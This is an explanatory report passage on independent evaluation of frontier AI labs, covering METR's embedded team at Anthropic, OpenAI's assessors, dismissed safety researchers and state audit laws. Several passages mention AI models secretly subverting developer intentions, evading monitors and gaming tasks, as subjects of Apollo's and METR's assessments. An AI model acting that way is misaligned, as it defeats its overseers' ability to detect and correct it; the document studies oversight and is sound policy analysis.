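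Six people may not be enough. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get teams of examiners who draw on decades of established practice. He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Krell had no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but his objection is reasonable, since Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each member of METR's team.

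A small team can still do useful work if it chooses its subjects well and the company can't predict its choices. It also has more time than the Hugging Face investigators had, so if the first set of records is inadequate, it can ask for another the next day.

### Anthropic's other evaluators

METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question with whatever access Anthropic gives them, and need its approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR. The third tier adds employee-like access. According to Clubic, new partners start with less access while Anthropic finds out whether they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the work.

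SecureBio is in the first tier. It has published a pilot review of one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports and is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights afterwards. For now, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, which is hard to reconcile with its own rule against letting developers hide poor results. If Anthropic approves a harsh review, the first tier will look like a sensible trial period. If the review never appears, outsiders won't know whether Anthropic blocked it or SecureBio ran short of staff.

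Accenture and Faculty, the AI company it bought in 2026, are to attack Anthropic's models in simulations, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. The partnership is at an early stage. Anthropic is also in preliminary talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Accenture and Anthropic each plan to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's investment would be at least $200 million a year, more than twice the implied budget of the UK's AI Security Institute.

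Money on this scale could train many new evaluators, but it comes from the company being evaluated. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially independent, yet it is paying Accenture directly for the first phase, though it would like the government or a dedicated fund to pay eventually. Until then, Accenture has more to lose than METR if Anthropic is unhappy, even if no single payment depends on what Accenture finds.

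### METR's study of faster development

The most revealing outside work at Anthropic so far is a METR study, published on November 5, of how quickly the company's AI development was speeding up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, explained that the study began well before the embedding programme and is separate from it.

From mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave METR internal data that included test scores for unreleased models and estimates of how models were progressing. METR also interviewed employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier.

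According to ETV Bharat, METR tried to work out how much of the acceleration came from computing power, data and better methods. It was confident that computing power used for training had not been growing faster than before, so this could not be the cause. Its researchers guessed that much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. They found no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would slow progress within 12 months, though they had changed their minds during the study and might have missed one. They also warned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks. Work that is hard to define or score may not have sped up nearly as much.

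METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions also prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates. METR wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He said that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that they might also give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. Someone who cares only about safety could accept the second reason. But both reasons lead to the same redactions, so readers can't tell how much would have been left in if Anthropic had no commercial secrets to protect.

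The drawback is considerable because other researchers cannot check whether the estimate depends on a few unusual tests, or try a different explanation, such as better training data. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions match his own, but this is not an independent check. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and news that AI is speeding up its research could impress investors as well as worry regulators.

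On the other hand, Anthropic did not use its redactions to make itself look good on every point. METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and its published study states that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR would have had little basis for that criticism without access to the private version. This criticism is the best evidence so far that inside access can produce more than additional test scores.

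A second evaluator could read all 100 pages under the same confidentiality terms and publish a short opinion on whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. The review might take a few weeks instead of 11 and would reveal none of Anthropic's methods. The Forum's condition that developers admit several organisations would make such a review easier to arrange.

Because the study was separate, its redactions don't show how Anthropic will treat the embedded team. But when Anthropic announced the embedding programme, it listed information about computing power and training as sensitive. If the predefined categories cover such information, METR's team could face equally large redactions in any report on the speed of development. The team's right to criticise those redactions would then be important, but readers still wouldn't see the missing evidence.

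### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's promise came into question before the company had named any embedded evaluators. Around the start of October, it dismissed safety and alignment employees Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had parted with three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A spokesperson told the newspaper that they had mishandled sensitive information outside the company's procedures.

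The three gave a different account on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired next.

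They also wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve its ability to monitor models, and support open discussion between its own safety researchers and those outside. They warned that their dismissal had frightened former colleagues.

OpenAI replied on October 9. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the letter on monitoring and promised to announce contracts with outside assessors within weeks, which OpenAI did.

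Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI has not published what the three shared or with whom. The three say nobody has explained the accusation to them, so they can't rebut it. Employers often keep such matters private, but OpenAI mentioned a further breach without describing it, which left its former employees under suspicion and the remaining staff without guidance.

The effect on embedded evaluation is much the same whichever account is true. An evaluator relies on employees to explain records and point out what the records omit. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a frank conversation with METR will get her fired. She gains nothing personally from the conversation, so she may well answer only what she is asked. OpenAI could reduce that fear by giving staff written rules about what they may tell an evaluator, and by giving its reasons in writing when it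 thinks someone has broken them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its "embedded assessors". Transluce is a research lab that studies and evaluates AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase and linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies committed to independent assessment. Thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise.

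Apollo has the most detailed terms. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and assess whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions. Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions.
- Demanding tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
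- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, which may bias its judgement of the programme, but Apollo itself announced these terms.

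METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, and monitoring alerts. Within these limits, METR sets its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a larger task, a broad survey of misalignment. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet agreed on its scope.

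Transluce will assess the tests that OpenAI uses to check alignment after a model's main training, and look for gaps in what they cover. It has six weeks and will see selected models, test results and safety documents. It cannot publicly share its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce intend to work together for about eight more weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

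Goodfire's researchers will use its software to examine models' inner workings during training, find faults and help improve alignment. They will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi considers this close to contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Goodfire mainly adds capacity to OpenAI's internal team, while the other three assessors mainly check that team's work. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but counting it as a fourth independent assessor overstates the size of the programme.

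### Approved contacts and no Slack

Critics objected most to the limits on talking to employees. OpenAI keeps a list of employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone not on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Transluce can also speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees at all.

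She also pointed out that none of them can read Slack, OpenAI's internal staff messaging service. Messages written at the time show what people knew and when, before anyone had a reason to revise their account. An evaluator with only official documents might never learn that an engineer had noticed something odd. The messages would have been valuable for finding out how OpenAI missed the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack.

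Apollo also cannot publish what it hears in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in September, Apollo can look for the gap in any monitoring records it has or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

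This rule is partly reasonable, because a remark over lunch may be wrong and OpenAI has a fair interest in not having it published as fact. ITPro reports that California sued the company at about the same time over what the state described as 80 incidents of lost control, so OpenAI's lawyers probably had their own reasons to want formal statements. But when Apollo can't verify a story from records, the rule gives OpenAI a large say over whether Apollo may publish it.

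A list of approved contacts also has a benefit, because employees on it know they are allowed to talk to the assessors, which Korbak evidently could not take for granted. But employees who are not on the list must let OpenAI know that they want to share a concern with the assessors, and this is hardest for those whose concerns reflect badly on their managers. OpenAI could keep the list for routine questions and let any employee raise a safety concern with an assessor in private.

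OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also argued that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and said it expected to deepen the relationships. No authority has set a standard, but the Forum's letter had been public for two months, and Altman had promised more than the programme delivers.

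All three dismissed employees saw the November terms as a retreat from that promise. Korbak called it "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company, he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. The three are not neutral witnesses, but the published terms support their main point.

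OpenAI's programme still improves on its recent practice. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post. Five months later, OpenAI accepted that it could not demand redactions from Apollo just because a finding was unfavourable.

### The two programmes compared

The table sets METR's place at Anthropic beside OpenAI's programme. SecureBio and Accenture are left out because they do not have employee-like access.

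| | Anthropic (METR) | OpenAI (four assessors) |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six from Apollo; numbers for the others unclear |
| Length | Apparently open-ended | Apollo four months; Transluce six weeks at first |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Set questions about alignment and safeguards |
| Staff contacts | Employees may talk to the team as to a colleague | Approved contacts for Apollo and Transluce |
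| Internal systems | Roughly those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, code, data and records; no Slack |
| Off limits | Customer data, privileged legal information, model architecture | For Apollo, whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can criticise | Redaction of confidential information; Transluce can't publish on internal-only models |

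The difference lies more in what the evaluators examine than in headcount, since Apollo's team is as large as METR's. METR can examine how Anthropic behaves as a company, including how it handles incidents. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor there could find every test well designed without learning whether managers had overruled the results.

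OpenAI brought in four organisations with different methods, as the Forum's second condition recommends, whereas Anthropic gives its highest level of access only to METR, so no other outside evaluator there has the access to notice anything METR misses. OpenAI's list of resources also includes source code, which may reveal more about how its models are built than Anthropic lets METR see, depending on which code OpenAI selects.

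Both companies chose their own evaluators, and both could presumably decline to renew an arrangement they regretted. Declining would be more awkward for Anthropic because METR can publish without its approval, and ending the programme abruptly after a critical report would attract attention. A six-week engagement at OpenAI can end on schedule without the company having to cancel it.

These comparisons cover only the terms of the embedded programmes. By late November, neither programme had produced a public report that would allow a comparison of what the evaluators found. A team with weaker rights may still find more if it asks better questions or if the company shares more than its contract requires.

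### Carrying lessons between rivals

METR is the only organisation that both companies have named as an embedded evaluator. Pooling should benefit from this, because a problem that METR understands at Anthropic may also exist at OpenAI, but confidentiality prevents much of that benefit. METR's team at Anthropic is closed off even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic, so it can't pass Anthropic's secrets to METR colleagues at OpenAI.

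The separation keeps one client's secrets from another and also limits what a thief could take. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which gave access only to public models.

But separation also makes evaluators harder to pool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two developers needs either four or eight evaluators in a given month, with equal probability and independently of the other. A single team of 12 that can move freely between them is too small only when both need eight, which happens one month in four. If the 12 are split into two closed teams of six, at least one team is too small in three months out of four. When only one developer needs eight, its team is short by two while the other has two evaluators idle.

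An evaluator could move people between companies after a waiting period. This would protect secrets that go out of date quickly, such as the abilities of a model about to be released. It would give less protection to lasting secrets, such as a training method, and experienced staff could work at neither company while they waited. For urgent work, then, each company's embedded team is almost a separate resource, even though one organisation employs both teams.

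Evaluators can more easily carry methods and judgement from one company to another. METR has publicly reported that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration shown in the company's private information. METR's staff can now ask OpenAI for the private version of any similar document without revealing anything about Anthropic. A team that has learned to recognise falsified records at one company will look for them at the next. Companies can't make people forget such skills by contract, and it wouldn't be sensible to try.

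More specific lessons are harder to take from one company to another without revealing their source. If METR's staff asked OpenAI about a rare fault in one kind of monitor, OpenAI might guess that Anthropic had found it. METR could avoid this by putting the question on a standard list that it uses at every company. The list would grow with experience, and no item would point to a particular developer. But it would take time to build, and it would cover only faults that somebody had already thought of.

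Detailed findings reach rivals mainly through published reports, so each redaction also limits what other developers can learn. In the November study this was partly intentional, because Anthropic did not want to help rivals speed up. The same report might also contain a useful warning about monitoring research done by AI agents. When a passage contains both a warning and information that could speed up rivals, the developer has an obvious reason to remove all of it, and the evaluator may be the only outsider able to separate the two.

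Evaluators need a faster way to warn other developers about urgent dangers. Irregular alerted OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, but a closed METR team that found a similar danger at Anthropic might need permission before alerting anyone else. Neither company seems to have announced an exception for such cases. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of warnings is voluntary, but an embedding agreement could let the evaluator warn other developers after, say, 48 hours, without revealing where the problem occurred.

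A simpler obstacle to comparing the two companies is that METR is doing different work at each. At Anthropic it can assess risks and practices in general, while at OpenAI it begins with one training run. Even complete reports from both would not show which company monitors its agents better. The second assessment at OpenAI could make that comparison possible, since its scope is still open. METR could run the same tests on both companies' monitoring systems and publish the two detection rates while keeping the designs of both systems secret.

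## Mandatory audits and the shortage of evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access voluntarily. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire independent auditors. The auditors will come from a small field. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

### What Illinois requires

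Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires some AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The rule applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It takes effect for each company on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.

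The auditor checks whether the company complies with the part of the law on safety frameworks. A framework is a published document that explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as its AI helping someone build a biological weapon. The law requires the company to follow its own framework, so the auditor must check whether it did. None of OpenAI's four embedded assessors has that task.

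Auditors may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the full versions of documents the company published with redactions. The company can require them to read the material on its premises and can restrict their notes. Their report must describe any material deviations from the law, assess the company's internal controls and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

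DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, but the law does not expressly allow an auditor to do the same. Readers may therefore find it harder to judge the redactions in a mandatory audit than in METR's voluntary work.

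The law also does not require the auditor to test a model. A company's framework must cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026), and its report on each new model must state how far they were involved. The law sets no minimum for their time or access, so a company could give outside testers four days with a new model and still pass its audit, as long as it had not promised more in its framework.

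A company that does not have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a deeper audit costs $1 million or more, so the first penalty could be cheaper than the audit. Avoiding embarrassment is probably a stronger incentive than avoiding the penalty. The law makes no exception for a company that cannot find a qualified auditor, though the penalty depends on how severe the violation is, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

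### California, New York and the European Union

California passed two laws on September 9, 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A developer that passes an audit to standards identified under the law can use the result in court if sued for harm, but the result does not settle the case.

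AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct the audits the bill covers without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The register should make it easier to identify and remove bad auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency estimated an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals the American testing centre's annual appropriation.

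When New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and help pay for the law's administration, but they won't need an audit. Advocates wanted compulsory audits in both New York's law and California's earlier law on frontier models, but the requirement was dropped from both, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

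The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a rule on testing, though developers choose whether to sign it. Signatories must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to a summary by the auditing institute AVERI in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). NPR reports that the EU's AI Act only recommends outside evaluators. Both descriptions can be right, because the Act is the law and the code is one way to comply with it.

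The code, as published in July 2025, also let a signatory go ahead without a qualified evaluator if it had searched early and still could not appoint one. The signatory then had to take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the model's risks were acceptable. This allowance for a shortage is more realistic than the Illinois rule, though it gives developers less reason to help new evaluators get started.

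### Voluntary pledges and a federal bill

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called it "morally binding". If a company breaks the pledge, critics can cite its written commitment.

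The Paris call for AI safety and security is voluntary too. BetaKit reports that Canada, France and four other countries signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, but it isn't clear how anyone will enforce this. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments had not signed.

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, which could lead to a binding national audit system. One of the bill's main provisions is for independent verification organisations, a model that Fathom proposed and helped to write into the bill. The government would license these organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The bill had not become law by October, when CNBC (2026) reported that evaluators had gained importance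 because there was no federal push for regulation. If Congress did require audits about as strict as those in Illinois, the state could accept compliance with the federal law instead of its own law.

### Staff and money

Evaluators have raised money faster than they have hired people. METR announced in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since donors may pay a commitment over several years. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for a technical employee, $71 million would pay 50 people for about four years. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, up from 20 in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Its staff has therefore grown less than 2.5-fold, while its funding has grown at least fivefold.

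Vals AI, a for-profit company, has hired faster, growing from eight employees to about 30 during 2026. It raised $40 million in August from investors who valued it at $400 million. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* reports that its revenue was already eight times its 2025 total. But Vals mainly measures how well models do professional work in particular industries, because customers will pay for that information. Its growth adds few people who can judge whether a model could help make a virus more dangerous.

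Even with Irregular's 45 or so employees added, METR and Vals have fewer people than the roughly 150 engineers Anthropic reassigned in 2026.

The yearly audits in Illinois may not strain the supply of evaluators much. If eight developers qualified, a number chosen only for illustration, and each audit took six people four months, as Apollo's assessment at OpenAI did, the audits would take 16 person-years in total. That is about a third of what a staff of METR's size can do in a year. Companies can also schedule their audits for quieter periods. Tests before a release are harder to staff because they need specialists at short notice, and several companies may need those specialists at once.

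Accounting and consulting firms could do much of the compliance work, since they already know how to examine internal controls. Illinois requires auditors to have experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, so a large firm could presumably qualify by bringing in a few. Organisations like METR and SecureBio would then have more time for testing. But a firm with few AI experts might check a developer's paperwork thoroughly and still miss a flaw in the tests it describes.

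### Why experience takes longer than hiring

New evaluators learn partly by working with experienced ones, which takes up the latter's time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organisation with 40 experienced staff hires 40 newcomers. For the first six months, each newcomer does a quarter of an experienced person's work but needs a quarter of an experienced person's time for training and checking. The newcomers' work equals that of ten experienced people, but training and checking them takes the time of ten, so the organisation's evaluation capacity stays the same during those months even though its staff has doubled.

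New evaluators also have no settled method to learn. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said that results reveal little beyond the specific settings of a test, though he thinks there is strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal. Unlike new financial auditors, who can learn established rules, new AI evaluators have to learn when to distrust a result, which takes practice with real models.

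Evaluators get their most useful practice from access that only developers can give. Anthropic gives new partners less access until they have shown that they can keep secrets and do the work. This is sensible for security, but it means that an evaluator founded in 2027 may not have examined an unreleased model in depth by the time the Illinois rule takes effect. Developers could shorten the delay by letting new organisations work on older models, where a leak would do less harm.

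### Recruiting from the same people

Developers and evaluators recruit many of the same people. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI for three years before she founded METR, and Miles Brundage led policy research there before he founded AVERI. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. These examples suggest that developers and evaluators compete for staff, though they do not show what share of evaluators' staff came from developers.

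Higher salaries at evaluators can therefore attract testers from the developers' own safety teams without increasing the total number of testers. Such a move can still be worthwhile, since a virologist at SecureBio can test several companies' models instead of one. But the developer loses someone who knew its systems, and it may offer more money to hire a virologist away from another organization.

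Personal ties between evaluators and developers are another problem. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. It has since adopted a conflict of interest policy under which it weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs. The field is so small that excluding everyone with a friend at a developer might leave nobody qualified to do the test.

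California's lawmakers faced a similar choice. Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version, according to CalMatters' summary, bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are working on the audit. It also bars an audit if the auditor has a relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The looser job restrictions make audits easier to staff, but an auditor who hopes to work for the company afterward still has a reason to be lenient.

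### Four levels of assurance

An audit's effect on the shortage depends on how deep it goes. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

- At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems.
- At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company.
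- At AAL-3, they take still less for granted, though the methods this requires are not yet ready.
- At AAL-4, also not yet feasible, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Depending on the level and scope of the audit, auditors might need access to a model's internals, its training process, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance documents and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors on its premises, or have an AI system summarise it for them. Summaries would also save time, but auditors would have to check that nothing important was missing from them.

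Illinois does not use these levels, but its access rule might support an audit at the second level because it covers all materials reasonably necessary for the work. But a company and its auditor could read "reasonably necessary" narrowly. Cooley warns developers that an audit report could guide regulators and become evidence in a lawsuit, so a company has a legal reason to keep the scope small.

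Deeper audits would take more time from the few available evaluators. If Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates mainly reflect staff time, the same evaluators could carry out at least 40 percent fewer deep audits than limited ones. If regulators require deep audits of every company before there are enough auditors, they may get shallow audits labeled as deep ones.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. They would combine periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents, because a developer may replace a model within weeks of an audit. This would give readers more current information than a yearly report. But reviews after releases would come in clusters, whereas companies can spread yearly audits across the year.

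To limit conflicts of interest, the paper proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people moving between developers and auditors in either direction wait for a time before starting. An oversight body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as a public board in the US oversees the accountants who audit listed companies. The waiting periods would reduce the number of available auditors, at least at first. The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know the practical problems but might also gain work from the proposals.

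### Who pays, who chooses and who waits

Brundage and colleagues also call for an urgent search for alternatives to making the audited company pay. None of the laws described here sets the order in which developers are served when there are too few evaluators, so the last column of the table shows what would probably happen under each model. "Waiting" may mean accepting a smaller test, because none of these laws requires a developer to postpone a release until an evaluator is free.

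| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who probably waits when releases coincide |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | The company | Companies that book late or offer less |
| All developers, through a levy | The body that runs the fund | Developers whose models the fund ranks as less urgent |
| Philanthropists | Evaluators choose their projects, but need the developer's consent for inside access | Developers whose models seem less important to the evaluator |
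| The public | A government, which may use its own testers | Developers whose models matter less to the government |

Having the audited company pay is the easiest arrangement to start, and both Illinois and California allow it. Companies can afford it, and a developer in a hurry can pay evaluators to hire more people. Both states forbid making the fee depend on the result, but a company can still choose a different auditor the next year. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for five years. A harsh first report can't affect that year's fee, but it could cost the auditor $4 million in future work. Freedman worries that evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue will "start rubber-stamping stuff".

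Accenture, which Anthropic pays for its embedded evaluators, also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, which adds to the possible conflict of interest. Neither company mentioned this possible conflict when announcing the evaluation partnership, according to NPR. Illinois forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but the law does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a partnership like this would disqualify a firm.

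A levy to fund audits would weaken the link between a company and its auditor. Anthropic has said that, in the long term, money for audits should come from "pooled or government sources". Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering the law, so it could collect the money this way, though it would need new legislation to spend it on auditors. Because every company would have to pay, none could benefit without contributing, as members of the Frontier Model Forum can with its voluntary fund.

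A levy could also pay evaluators to be available in quiet months, so that they would have enough staff when several models came out together. A company that pays only for its own audits has little reason to fund this shared reserve. It is hard to decide how much each developer owes. Equal shares would be unfair to a company that releases one model a year, but a charge for each release would tempt companies to describe new models as updates.

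Philanthropy gives an evaluator the most freedom to study what a company would rather not pay for. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. If it carried out a mandatory audit on these terms, its donors would be paying for legal compliance by a company with more than $500 million in revenue. They might reasonably prefer to fund research that nobody else will support. An evaluator funded by donations also has no duty to audit a particular developer, so a law that requires audits can't rely on it.

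Public money can pay for a government's own testers or for private evaluators. The European AI Office, for example, has a small contract with METR for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. A government can test the most dangerous model first, whether or not its developer is rich. But it can also delay a test for political reasons or cut the budget, and the American centre's experience shows that these risks are real.

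A law could also require the developer to pay a standard fee while a public agency picked the auditor from an approved list for a fixed term of several years. The auditor would then have much less reason to please the developer, and taxpayers would not have to pay for the audit. California's designated organisations could form such a list, but it would need to be fairly long. If only three organisations qualified and two already did other work for the developer, the agency would have only one left to pick.

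## A joint standards body and the limits of competition law

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would certify auditors and write common safety standards for the most advanced models. They have provisionally called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. It could go further than the Frontier Model Forum, through which companies share warnings voluntarily. But when competitors agree on how to test models before release, they come close to agreeing on when to sell them, and US competition law restricts such agreements.

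### From Hassabis's essay to a private plan

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay calling for a US-led body to test the most powerful models. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, and the body would test them for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. This would apply to foreign and American models, including those anyone can download freely. Independent experts would hold most of the board seats. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

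Axios reports that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, but *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) gives the period as at least 30 days. If 30 days is the minimum, testers would get roughly the time an independent evaluation often needs. If it is the maximum, a developer could submit a model two days before release and still comply.

Hassabis wanted substantial funding, mostly from the industry, to attract good technical staff and pay for computing power. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs $350,000 a year. At that rate, 100 employees would cost $35 million a year, more than ten times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue.

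The White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with the help of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a July Bloomberg report cited by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Kahn adds that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, would have overseen the new body. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

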